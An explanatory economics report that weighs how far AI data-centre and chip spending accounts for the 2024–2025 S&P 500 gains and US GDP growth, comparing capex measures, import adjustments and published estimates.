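# AI share gains and AI capital spending: how much of the 2024–2025 market rise does investment in data centres and chips explain?

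## Share prices, capital spending and GDP: the background

The S&P 500 is an index of 500 large US companies that investors treat as a stand-in for the American stock market. It rose 43.5% from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, based on yearly returns in *Market Attributes* (Silverblatt, 2025), compiled for the company that runs the index. Companies tied to artificial intelligence (AI) led the rise. Over the same two years, a few of them, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (the parent of Facebook), spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI systems run.

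Both trends continued in 2026. J.P. Morgan puts the capital spending of the largest data centre owners at nearly $791 billion for the year. The index closed at 7,404.20 on 1 December 2026 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026), about 8% above its level at the end of 2025.

Economists and investors disagree about how AI share gains and AI capital spending are connected. Some think investment in data centres and chips accounts for most of the market's gain and a good part of US economic growth, while others find its effect modest. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use the word "explain" in different senses.

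### Who sells, who buys and who uses AI equipment

AI systems need specialised chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga divide the industry into companies that make the hardware, companies that own the data centres, and labs that build the AI models. Money mostly flows from users to the labs, from the labs to data centre owners for computing time, and from the owners to the hardware makers.

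Among the equipment suppliers, Nvidia leads in chip design, followed by AMD and Broadcom. These American companies mostly don't manufacture the chips they design. Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung do much of the manufacturing, and companies such as Dell, Hewlett Packard and SuperMicro put the finished chips into servers, often in Asia or Mexico. Each stage has few competitors and high profit margins.

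The main buyers are the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centre fleets: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google) and Meta, with Oracle often included. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65% of the world market for cloud computing, which means renting out computing capacity. Meta mostly uses its capacity for its own apps. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave also rent out AI chips.

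AI labs train the models and sell access to them by subscription or at a price per million tokens (a token is roughly a word). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have bought most of their computing from the cloud companies instead of owning large data centres. Google and Meta run their own labs.

The groups overlap. CaixaBank Research's *The AI buzz in financial markets* (2026) points out that Google designs chips, owns data centres, builds the Gemini models and puts them into its own products. Suppliers and data centre owners also invest in their customers. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to running its data centres largely on Nvidia chips. Suppliers may therefore be funding some of their own future sales.

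All of these companies depend on power suppliers. J.P. Morgan strategist Michael Cembalest keeps a list of 40 AI-related stocks, of which about 30 are direct AI businesses and the other ten are utilities or makers of capital equipment (Cembalest, 2025, *The Blob*). Such companies can gain a lot from a single customer. Shares in Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, rose more than 18% on 1 December 2026 amid reports that SpaceX planned to use its fuel cells to power a Texas data centre.

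Some major AI companies are not in the S&P 500. TSMC and Samsung are foreign, and OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout 2024 and 2025. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), but it is not yet eligible for the index. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) decided in June to keep its entry rules, which require 12 months of trading and positive earnings, with no exception for very large newcomers. The 2024–2025 rise in the index therefore reflects the labs' performance only indirectly, through the listed companies that sell to them or own stakes in them.

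AI's share is also hard to measure because hyperscalers don't report AI revenue separately from ordinary cloud revenue, which Carpinelli and colleagues think is probably still larger. An analyst who counts Amazon as an AI-linked company also includes its online retail business.

### Market value, capital spending and GDP

A company's market value is its share price times the number of its shares. It is a stock in the economist's sense, an amount that exists at a moment, like the water in a bathtub. In principle it depends on the profits investors expect, with later profits counting for less:

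market value = expected profit in year 1 ÷ (1 + r) + expected profit in year 2 ÷ (1 + r)² + …

Here r is the yearly return that investors demand, and "profit" means the cash available to shareholders. If a company is expected to earn $10 billion every year for ever and r is 10%, its value is $100 billion. If investors start to expect $12 billion a year instead, the value immediately rises to $120 billion, even though the company has sold nothing extra. If expected profit stays at $10 billion but r falls from 10% to 8%, the value rises to $125 billion.

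Capital spending is a flow, an amount per year, like water running from the tap. It covers money for things that last, such as buildings, servers and power equipment. Gross domestic product (GDP) is a flow too: the value of everything produced inside a country in a year. Statisticians add it up as

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

The GDP calculation subtracts imports because its other items include goods made abroad. Suppose a hyperscaler buys $100 million of servers built entirely in Taiwan and installs them in Virginia. US investment and imports both rise by $100 million, so GDP rises only by the value of the installation work. If the same company puts the servers in Ireland, the spending still appears in its accounts but not in US investment. This matters because most estimates put only about half of the world's data centre capacity in the United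 States.

Share prices can therefore rise while GDP hardly moves. Nvidia's shareholders, for example, profit from a chip made in Taiwan and used in an Irish data centre. Share prices can also rise before the investment takes place. When Oracle announced in 2025 that OpenAI would rent computing capacity from it, Oracle's shares rose by 25 to 30%. As Cembalest put it, OpenAI had promised about $60 billion a year, which it was not yet earning, for facilities Oracle had not yet built. The capital spending, and whatever part of it counts as US output, would follow over years.

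Chase's *Top Market Takeaways* (2025) also notes that investors can anticipate capital spending well before it appears in economic data. Its strategist, Vinny Amaru, nonetheless thought that AI construction drove both share prices and growth in the first half of 2025. But the two can rise together by very different amounts. Over the whole of 2025, the S&P 500 returned 17.88% with dividends, while US GDP grew 2.1% after inflation, according to the official table that DBnomics reproduces in *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* (2026). There is no reason to expect these figures to match, even after adjusting the S&P 500 return for inflation.

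### Weights, percentage points and annualised rates

The S&P 500 weights each company by the market value of its freely tradable shares, as S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Index Mathematics Methodology* sets out. A company's contribution to the index return is its weight at the start of the period times its return. A company with a 5% weight and a 40% return contributes 2 percentage points, which is a tenth of the gain if the index returns 20%. Large companies therefore affect the index most. At the end of 2025, the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) made up 34.9% of it.

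Contributions to GDP growth work in much the same way. A spending category that makes up 2% of GDP and grows 25% adds roughly half a percentage point to GDP growth. That is an eighth of the total when GDP grows 4% and half when it grows 1%. If other categories shrink, a single category can account for more than 100% of GDP growth.

The BEA, the government agency that compiles US GDP, illustrates contributions to GDP growth with the last quarter of 2003, when consumer spending accounted for 2.2 percentage points of 3.6% growth. If consumer spending had not changed, the agency says, GDP would have grown 1.4%. This assumes that everything else would have stayed the same, but companies would have imported less and interest rates might have fallen.

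US quarterly growth figures are also reported at an annual rate, meaning the growth a full year would bring if the quarter's pace lasted. In the BEA's example, GDP rose by a factor of 1.0099 in one quarter, or just under 1%, which compounds over four quarters to an annualised rate of 4.0%. The gap between the quarterly and annualised rates is much larger for fast-growing categories. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annualised 104% in the first quarter of 2025, but the actual increase over those three months was about 20%.

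### The returns, and where to start counting

A price return measures only the change in the index. A total return adds dividends, assuming investors reinvest them in the index. Silverblatt gives both for each calendar year, along with the change in the combined market value of the index's companies. Compounding his yearly returns gives the returns over longer periods.

| Period | Price return | Total return | Change in market value |
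|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −19.44% | −18.11% | −$8.2 trillion |
| 2023 | 24.23% | 26.29% | +$7.9 trillion |
| 2024 | 23.31% | 25.02% | +$9.8 trillion |
| 2025 | 16.39% | 17.88% | +$8.6 trillion |
| 2024–2025 | 43.5% | 47.4% | +$18.4 trillion |
| 2023–2025 | 78.3% | 86.1% | +$26.3 trillion |

The index's members were worth $58.4 trillion at the end of 2025. Their combined value had risen by 46% in two years, slightly more than the index itself, because the index company adjusts its calculation so that replacing one member with another doesn't move the index. A share of the dollar gain is therefore close to, but not the same as, a share of the index return.

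Many estimates of AI's role use neither of those longer windows and instead begin in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. That start date makes sense because it is when the technology reached a mass public and investors began to sort companies by their stake in it. But it also falls near the end of a very bad year for shares, so some of the gain since then is recovery. The index's total return to the end of 2025 was 86% measured from the end of 2022, but 52% measured from the end of 2021.

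The effect is stronger for the companies that matter most here. Communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, fell 40.42% in 2022 and rose 54.36% in 2023, which still left it about 8% below its level at the end of 2021. An analyst who measures from November 2022 counts nearly all of the rebound as a gain of the AI era, while one who measures from December 2023 excludes it.

### Three meanings of "explained by AI spending"

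The accounting meaning of "explain" is about which companies the gain came from. An analyst lists AI-linked companies, adds up their contributions to the index return and divides the total by that return. The calculation does not require AI to have caused the gain. Cembalest's list of direct AI stocks, for example, includes Intel, whose market value fell between November 2022 and September 2025.

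In the causal sense, the question is how much lower share prices would be if the spending had not happened. This is harder to answer because nobody can observe what prices would have been without the spending. Prices and spending can also rise together because of a common cause. If investors come to expect large profits from AI, they bid up Microsoft's shares, and the same expectation leads Microsoft's managers to build data centres. The spending may then have done little to raise the share price.

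Writers often slip from the accounting meaning to the causal one. EconoFact's *Have AI-related companies driven stock gains since the launch of ChatGPT* (2026) answers "Yes", relying mainly on a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI-related stocks were responsible for 75% of S&P 500 returns. The word "driven" implies causation, but the estimate is an accounting share.

Whether share prices are justified depends on how much the spending will earn. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the recurring question as whether the rise in technology shares is "justified by a credible and sustainable expansion in their underlying profitability". Market professionals disagree. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain*, reports that the ten largest companies in the index made 34% of its profits in May 2026 and held 41% of its market value, which worries some strategists.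 Others reply that earnings have also been rising fast.

A hypothetical company, Frostline, shows how far the answers can differ. It makes cooling equipment and sells most of it to data centres. At the end of 2023 it is worth $100 billion, or 0.25% of an index worth $40 trillion. Two years later it is worth $160 billion. Every list of AI-linked companies includes it, so the accounting answer is the whole $60 billion gain, or 0.15 percentage points of index return.

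Suppose we knew why Frostline's market value rose by $60 billion. Investors' required return fell for all companies, which added $15 billion, and Frostline closed a loss-making division, which added $20 billion. The remaining $25 billion came from data-centre orders. Investors expect these to bring $2.5 billion of extra profit a year for ever, which is worth $25 billion at a required return of 10%. AI spending therefore caused about 42% of the gain.

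Whether even that sum is justified depends on future orders. If the hyperscalers find AI unprofitable and stop building after four years, those four years of extra profit are worth only about $8 billion today. If the extra profit instead grows by 3% a year, it is worth about $36 billion, and Frostline's shares were too cheap.

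## What counts as AI capital spending, and how large it is

AI capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets used for AI: data centre buildings, servers, chips, networking gear and power equipment. No official figure exists. Companies report their total spending on property and equipment, which includes non-AI items such as delivery vans, and government statisticians sort investment by type of product rather than by use. Analysts therefore adjust one of these two sources. Company accounts cover a few firms' spending worldwide, while the national accounts, from which the BEA calculates GDP, cover all firms' spending in the US.

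### What five companies report

Listed US companies report their purchases of property and equipment in their cash-flow statements. The table shows these figures, in billions of dollars, for the five largest spenders, as collected by Wachter and Wachter (2026) in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. The last column updates 2026 with the guidance the companies had given by late October, from Fitzgerald's (2026) quarterly tally in *Follow the CAPEX*.

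| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast in June | 2026, guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft (fiscal years to 2025) | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle (fiscal years to 2025) | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | about 80 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 800–820 |
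| Share of US GDP | 0.6% | – | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | about 2.6% |

Oracle's last figure is an estimate. The company spent about $35 billion from December 2025 to May 2026, and Hagan (2026) reports in *AI Capex* that Oracle expects to spend up to $90–95 billion in the fiscal year that began in June. Adding half of that gives about $80 billion for the twelve months to November 2026.

Spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, rose 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and has grown even faster in 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September and need to spend at least $200 billion more by the end of December to meet their guidance. For comparison, Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom at about 1.5% of GDP.

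The GDP shares are the companies' worldwide spending as a percentage of US GDP. The 1.2% for 2025 gives a sense of scale, but AI investment inside the United States was smaller.

Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, think the trend in company spending clearly reflects the AI boom, but the level is hard to interpret because it includes spending unrelated to AI. They add that hyperscalers are leasing a growing share of their data centres, so the totals could increasingly understate spending on AI infrastructure. The first problem overstates AI spending and the second understates it, and the size of each can vary.

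### Why totals for the same year differ

The technology news site Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025. That is more than the $381 billion in the table, even though the table includes a fifth company. Both figures are defensible, and Microsoft accounts for most of the gap.

| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Five companies, as in the table | 381 |
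| Leave out Oracle | −21 |
| Count Microsoft's calendar year instead of its fiscal year | +19 |
| Add Microsoft's finance leases, April–September 2025 | +22 |
| Remainder: finance leases in other quarters, Amazon's leases, rounding | +9 |
| Four companies, as reported | 410 |

Microsoft's fiscal year 2025 ran from July 2024 to June 2025, so it excludes the second half of calendar 2025, when spending was much higher. The quarterly amounts and growth rates in Wachter and Wachter imply that Microsoft paid out about $17 billion in each of the first two quarters of calendar 2025, $19 billion in the third and $30 billion in the fourth. That makes $83 billion for the calendar year, against $65 billion for the fiscal year.

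The larger item is finance leases. A finance lease is a rental so long, or so close to a purchase, that accountants treat it as buying the asset on credit. Companies include these leases in capital spending in different ways. Suppose a company takes a $10 billion data centre on a 15-year finance lease:

- Microsoft's headline total includes the full $10 billion when the lease starts.
- Meta's total includes only the part of each year's payments that reduces the debt, perhaps half a billion dollars in an early year. Meta (2026) accordingly words its guidance as capital expenditures "including principal payments on finance leases".
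- The cash-flow lines that Amazon and Alphabet report include nothing.

The Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 (2026), in *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*, reports that Microsoft's capital spending in July–September 2026 was $39.4 billion in cash and $45.2 billion in total. The difference was larger a year earlier. The growth rates that Hagan and Fitzgerald report imply that Microsoft's total was about $24 billion in April–June 2025, when it paid out $17 billion in cash, and about $35 billion in July–September 2025, when it paid out $19 billion.

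Reported capital spending can change without any change in construction. In July 2026 Microsoft lowered its figure for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion. Hagan attributes the drop to an accounting change, as the company now assumes that a data centre lasts 25 years instead of 15. This probably lowers the figure through the test for a finance lease, which depends partly on whether the lease covers most of the building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so some leases become ordinary rent, which is not counted as capital spending. Microsoft cut the figure again in October, to $170 billion, because outside companies were late in delivering computing capacity. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*).

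The totals for 2024 differ for similar reasons. The five companies in the table spent $226 billion. Carpinelli and colleagues also use fiscal years but add Tesla, IBM and CoreWeave, which brings their total to $245 billion. Fitzgerald's figures imply about $250 billion for just four companies, because he counts calendar years and includes finance leases. In July, the data company FactSet estimated that hyperscalers would spend nearly $800 billion in 2026, including finance leases and customer prepayments, as EconoTimes reports in *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

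### Finding AI in the national accounts

The BEA has no category for AI, so analysts add up categories that contain much of it. Soto and colleagues use four.

| Category | The AI part | What else is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | Servers and the AI chips inside them | Office computers |
| Software | AI software that companies buy or write | All other business software |
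| Data centre construction | Buildings for AI servers | Buildings for ordinary cloud services |
| Power facilities | Power supply for data centres | Power supply for factories and everything else |

They leave out communications equipment. It includes the networking gear in data centres, but also equipment for mobile phone networks and broadcasting.

Data centre construction is the category most clearly tied to the AI boom, but counting only construction leaves out about two-thirds of the spending. One estimate that Wachter and Wachter cite puts a gigawatt of AI data centre capacity at about $11 billion for the building, $2 billion for power connections and $28 billion for chips, networking and storage. Similarly, Alphabet spent about 65% of its infrastructure budget in the third quarter of 2026 on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres.

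Including software overstates AI investment. Carpinelli and colleagues note that the US invests roughly three times as much in software as in computers. Investment in information processing equipment and software together comes to about 4% of GDP, or some $1.2 trillion in 2025. That is three times what the five companies spent worldwide, and most of it would have been spent without AI. The total may also leave out some AI investment, because statisticians may classify AI servers as parts that companies use up in production instead of as long-lived equipment.

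To separate AI from everything else, analysts often compare investment with its earlier trend. They take a category, extend its path from before 2023 and count everything above that line as AI:

AI investment in year *t* = actual investment in year *t* − investment in 2022 × (1 + g)^(*t* − 2022)

Here g is the yearly growth rate before the boom. Suppose businesses bought $200 billion of computers in 2022 and $350 billion in 2025. If purchases would otherwise have stayed flat, AI accounts for $150 billion of the 2025 figure. If they would have grown 5% a year, they would have reached about $232 billion without AI, so AI accounts for $118 billion. At 10% growth, AI's part falls to $84 billion, a little over half the first estimate, from the same spending data.

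Soto and colleagues warn that the method becomes less reliable with time, as other changes push investment away from the old trend. For example, Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and businesses replaced old PCs. A year later, Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences and devices was down 22%, partly because demand had been unusually high the year before, reports 陆 (2026) in *微软最新财报出炉*. PC makers and distributors had also cut their stocks, and the PC market was weak. The trend method would count spending on the extra PCs of 2025 as AI investment. The method can also understate AI investment. If a cloud company buys AI servers instead of ordinary ones, ordinary spending falls below its trend, and the estimate of AI investment is too low by that amount.

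Soto and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve working paper by Brandsaas, García and colleagues (2025), *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, as an example of the approach. Its main contribution is a forecasting method. The economists used data on individual building projects to estimate how many projects companies abandon and how long the others take to start and finish. Adding up the projects reproduced the recent history of data centre investment in the national accounts. Their forecast for the United States in 2027 ranges from $360 billion, if companies announce new projects at a quarter of the average 2024–2025 pace, to $930 billion, if they announce them at twice that pace.

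### Five hard cases

Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, which have little to do with AI. This is a large problem because Amazon is consistently the biggest spender. Soto and colleagues calculate that servers and networking gear made up only about a third of its gross property and equipment at the end of 2025. Computing's share of new spending may be higher, because that figure covers assets accumulated over many years and leaves out data centre buildings. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital spending, or 65%, though AWS also runs many ordinary websites and databases. The national accounts handle warehouses better, since they don't fall into any of the four categories.

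When Meta or Microsoft buys computing time from CoreWeave, it records an operating cost, because CoreWeave's contracts count as services and not as leases. The chips and servers appear only in CoreWeave's accounts. A full count of AI capital spending should therefore include CoreWeave's own, which was $9.6 billion in 2024 and $21.5 billion in 2025, including equipment that suppliers financed. Wachter and Wachter also add the spending of three similar companies (Crusoe, IREN and Lambda) and of xAI. Together, the five companies add about $17 billion in 2024 and $41 billion in 2025.

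Adding up every data centre owner's spending, however, could count some buildings twice. Applied Digital and Hut 8 lease out facilities, and if the tenant records a finance lease, the same building can appear in both companies' spending. Joint ventures are even harder to count. Meta owns 20% of two data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will rent the facilities when they open, but other investors are paying for most of the construction. Oracle's reported spending leaves out chips that its customers pay for in advance or supply themselves, so the equipment running in its data centres may be worth 1.3 to 2 times the reported amount.

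A US company's data centre in Ireland is not US investment, so only the US share of the companies' totals counts. That share is probably higher than the US share of world data centre capacity, which is about half, because Chinese companies own much of the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft said that more than half of its planned spending of about $80 billion in fiscal 2025 would be in the United States. None of the companies in the table gives a precise figure for its US share. Conversely, a foreign company's data centre in Texas is US investment but is not in the table.

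Investment in computers includes both the AI servers that hyperscalers buy and the laptop a business buys for an accountant. The laptop is not AI capital spending, even if the accountant uses ChatGPT all day. Subtracting the trend in computer investment removes normal laptop purchases, but not a surge in them like the one in 2025.

By June 2025, Microsoft had signed leases worth $92.7 billion, mainly for data centres, that had not yet started. By March 2026 the amount had risen to $196.6 billion. These leases start at various dates up to fiscal 2031, and each will count as capital spending only once it starts, and only if it is a finance lease rather than ordinary rent. If the leases ran for 15 years on average, payments on the March 2026 total would be about $13 billion a year.

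Alphabet's commitments are larger. At the end of September 2026 it had promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, capacity and energy in future years, up from $332 billion in March, and had a further $152 billion in leases that had not started and other obligations. These commitments are a useful guide to what the company expects to need, but they should not be included in its spending for the year it signs them, because the equipment would then be counted again on delivery.

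### A range for the United States

An estimate of US spending can start from the companies' worldwide totals. The four largest companies spent about $250 billion in calendar year 2024 and $410 billion in 2025, including finance leases. Oracle adds roughly $11 billion and $34 billion, after shifting its fiscal quarters to fit the calendar. CoreWeave, xAI and the three smaller companies add $17 billion and $41 billion, which brings the worldwide totals to about $280 billion and $485 billion.

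Estimating AI capital spending in the United States requires subtracting non-AI spending and spending abroad from the total. The low estimate counts as AI only the spending above a baseline that starts at $155 billion in 2022 and grows 10% a year, and assumes that half of it is in the United States. The high estimate counts all data centre spending as AI and subtracts only Amazon's spending outside AWS. That was about 30% of Amazon's total in the third quarter of 2025, based on Fitzgerald's growth rates, and is assumed to be 40% for 2024. The high estimate then assumes that three-quarters of the remainder is in the United States.

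| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide spending, ten companies | 280 | 485 |
| Low: above the pre-boom trend | 90 | 280 |
| Low: US half | **45** | **140** |
| High: all except Amazon's non-cloud spending | 245 | 445 |
| High: US three-quarters | **185** | **335** |

The 50% and 75% figures and the 10% growth rate are judgments. The growth rate matters much more for 2024 than for 2025 because the boom was still small in 2024. The low estimate is also a few billion dollars too high, because the 2022 baseline mostly excludes finance leases and the later totals include them.

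Construction data provide a rough check on these ranges. US data centre construction came to about $41 billion in 2025, up about a third from 2024. If the building accounts for $11 billion of every $41 billion spent on a complete AI data centre, total investment was about $115 billion in 2024 and $155 billion in 2025. Both totals are within the ranges, though the 2025 one is near the bottom. They include data centres with no AI in them but miss new servers that companies put into existing buildings, so the check cannot rule out the upper half of the ranges.

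A reasonable range for AI capital spending is therefore $45–185 billion in 2024 and $140–335 billion in 2025, or 0.2–0.6% and 0.5–1.1% of GDP. Assuming a flat baseline of $155 billion and a US share of 60%, the single figures are about $75 billion in 2024 and $200 billion in 2025. That is growth of about 170%, much faster than the 69% in the table. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) gives a closer estimate, that US spending on computing power for AI grew by over 140% in each of those years. It measures the cost of training and running models, not the cost of building data centres, so the two growth rates need not match. But both suggest that AI was a small part of the hyperscalers' spending at the start of 2024 and a large part by the end of 2025.

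## How much AI investment added to measured GDP growth

AI capital spending in the United States probably rose from about $75 billion to $200 billion in 2025, an increase of about 0.4% of GDP. As a first guess, it therefore added 0.4 percentage points to the year's growth, or less if much of the equipment was imported. Published estimates of its contribution range from zero to 92% of growth, mostly because they cover different months, include different categories of spending and treat imports differently.

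### The formula, worked for the first half of 2025

This formula gives a category's contribution to GDP growth in a single quarter, with growth measured after inflation:

contribution = share of GDP in the previous quarter × growth over the quarter × 4

Multiplying the result by four gives an annual rate, like the headline growth figure. Soto and colleagues also correct for compounding, which changes the results below by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

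The category that analysts most often use for AI is information processing equipment and software, which makes up about 4% of GDP. Applying the formula to the growth rates in Carpinelli and colleagues gives these contributions:

| 2025 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the category, annualised | 36.1% | 19.7% | 5.4% |
| Growth over the quarter | 8.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
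| Contribution to GDP growth, in points | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| GDP growth, as then published | −0.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% |

Equipment and software contributed an average of 1.0 percentage point to GDP growth over the first half of the year, when growth averaged 1.6%. That is a little under two-thirds of growth, before any adjustment for imports. The investment research firm Evercore ISI put the share at 70% for the same six months.

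The best-known figure is higher. In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that this 4% of GDP had accounted for 92% of growth in the first half, and that without it GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1%, as Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. With growth at 1.6%, a 92% share means a contribution of nearly 1.5 points, about 50% more than the table gives. Small differences in method matter a lot because total growth was so low that each extra tenth of a point of contribution adds about six percentage points to the share.

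The share of growth is meaningless for the first quarter. Equipment and software added 1.3 points while GDP shrank by 0.6%, which makes their share about −200%. The BEA has since revised that fall to a rise of 0.1%, according to the latest series in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. If the investment figure stayed the same, its share would now be 1,300%. Second-quarter growth is now 4%, which lifts the half-year average to about 2%. Furman's 1.5 points would be about 73% of that, and the 1.0 point in the table about half.

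A share of growth also depends on how much the rest of the economy grows. Consumer spending, normally the largest contributor, added only 0.4 points in the first quarter of 2025, when companies were rushing to import goods before new tariffs took effect. By the third quarter, consumer spending added 2.4 points, and equipment and software made up only about 5% of growth. Contributions in percentage points don't have this problem, so they are better for comparisons.

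Later articles also described the 92% more narrowly than Furman did. His category included all business software and equipment, whether or not it was linked to AI. Lichtenberg's headline attributed the 92% to "data centers", and *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026), an article in the Richmond Fed's magazine, attributed it to "AI investments". Furman thought that other sectors would have grown faster without the AI boom, and that this might have offset about half of what the boom added.

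### One imported server

An imported machine adds the same amount to investment and to imports, which are subtracted from GDP, so only the part of an AI project produced in the United States raises GDP. The investment and the import can also be recorded in different quarters.

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that bringing a rack of 72 Nvidia chips into service costs about $4.5 million, two-thirds of it for the rack itself. Suppose a US distributor imports the rack for $2.8 million and sells it to a cloud company for $3 million, and US firms provide the building, power and cooling for $1.5 million. The distributor's unsold stock counts as inventories, which are part of investment in GDP.

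| Millions of dollars | Equipment and buildings | Change in inventories | Imports | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: the distributor imports the rack | 0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| April: the cloud company buys it | +3.0 | −2.8 | 0 | +0.2 |
| May: US firms finish the building, power and cooling | +1.5 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Whole project | +4.5 | 0 | 2.8 | +1.7 |

The gross contribution is $4.5 million, of which $1.7 million (38%) remains after adjusting for imports. The rack's foreign content adds nothing to GDP, but importing it doesn't make GDP lower than it would have been without the project.

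The table also shows why quarterly estimates are volatile. An analyst who subtracts imports from AI investment without accounting for inventories would find −$2.8 million in the first quarter and +$4.5 million in the second, when the true effects are zero and $1.7 million. The errors cancel over the two quarters, so full-year estimates are more reliable. In early 2025, imports of computers and parts grew at an annualised 236%. If some of those machines were still in warehouses at the end of March, import-adjusted estimates are too low for that quarter and too high for later ones.

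An unusually large share of the value of AI equipment comes from abroad. In the first three quarters of 2025, imports of computers and parts were worth more than half of all US investment in information processing equipment. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, calculates that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023 (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*). About half of these products were computer hardware, and the rest included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems.

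### The estimates for 2025

In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, St. Louis Fed economists Rubinton and Patro (2026) estimated that AI-related investment made up 39% of GDP growth. They counted information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data centre construction, and did not subtract imports.

Secondary reports disagree about which period the 39% covers. Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year* (2026) dates it to the third quarter of 2025, probably because the economists published their post when the third-quarter data came out, but the St. Louis Fed's abstract refers to the first nine months of the year. The arithmetic supports the nine-month period. In the third quarter alone, 39% of growth would have been 1.7 points, but equipment and software contributed only about 0.2, and R&D and data centre construction could not have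 made up the difference. Growth over the nine months averaged 2.5%, so 39% comes to about 1.0 point.

Rubinton thinks the 39% is probably the maximum, because it includes some software, computers and research unrelated to AI. "It's not like AI is propping up the economy," she told Shira Ovide of the *Washington Post*, whose article appears in JL (2026), *Goldman Sachs, Others, Say AI Contributed "Basically Zero" To 2025 US Economy*.

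Carpinelli and colleagues started with the contribution of equipment and software investment to GDP growth and subtracted imports of technology goods. This reduced the contribution in the first quarter of 2025 from above 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The import-adjusted contributions for the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the average as around 20% of GDP growth, but their three figures average less than 0.4 points, which is closer to 15% of the average growth of 2.5%.

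Four estimates cover the whole of 2025:

- MRB Partners, an investment research firm, found about 0.9 points before imports and 0.4–0.5 after subtracting imports of computers, chips and telecommunications equipment, according to a summary by Peerlabs (2026).
- Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* gives 0.4 points as officially measured.
- Joseph Politano, who writes the newsletter Apricitas Economics, calculated that AI-related spending contributed about 0.2 of the year's 2.2 points of growth.
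- Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, put the contribution at "basically zero".

In autumn 2025 an investment chief at Morgan Stanley cited an estimate that data centre spending was adding about 1 percentage point to GDP growth, and J.P. Morgan's asset management arm put AI's contribution at 1.1 points. By February 2026, according to Ovide, economists at both banks were among those who thought the direct contribution might have been as little as zero.

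The table compares the estimates. Where analysts gave only a share of growth, the percentage-point figures are approximate and based on the growth rates published at the time.

| Estimate | Period in 2025 | What it counts | Points before imports | Points after imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | January–June | Information processing equipment, software | 1.5 | – |
| Evercore ISI | January–June | AI investment | 1.1 | similar to Carpinelli and colleagues |
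| Rubinton and Patro | January–September | Equipment, software, R&D, data centre construction | 1.0 | – |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | January–September | Equipment, software | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| MRB Partners | Full year | AI-related investment | 0.9 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Morningstar | Full year | Data centre equipment and buildings, AI services | – | 0.4 |
| Politano | Full year | AI-related spending | – | 0.2 |
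| Goldman Sachs | Full year | AI investment | – | about 0 |

The disagreement looks much smaller in percentage points than in shares of growth. The estimates range from 0.7 to 1.5 points before subtracting imports and from zero to 0.5 points after.

### Why some find the contribution large and others modest

People who find AI's contribution large can defend leaving imports in the estimate because, as Politano points out, analysts rarely subtract them from other categories. The 2.4 points that consumers added to growth, for example, include foreign-made sofas and phones. Comparing that figure with an import-adjusted 0.2 points for AI therefore exaggerates the gap. Politano still subtracts imports for AI "because so much is imported".

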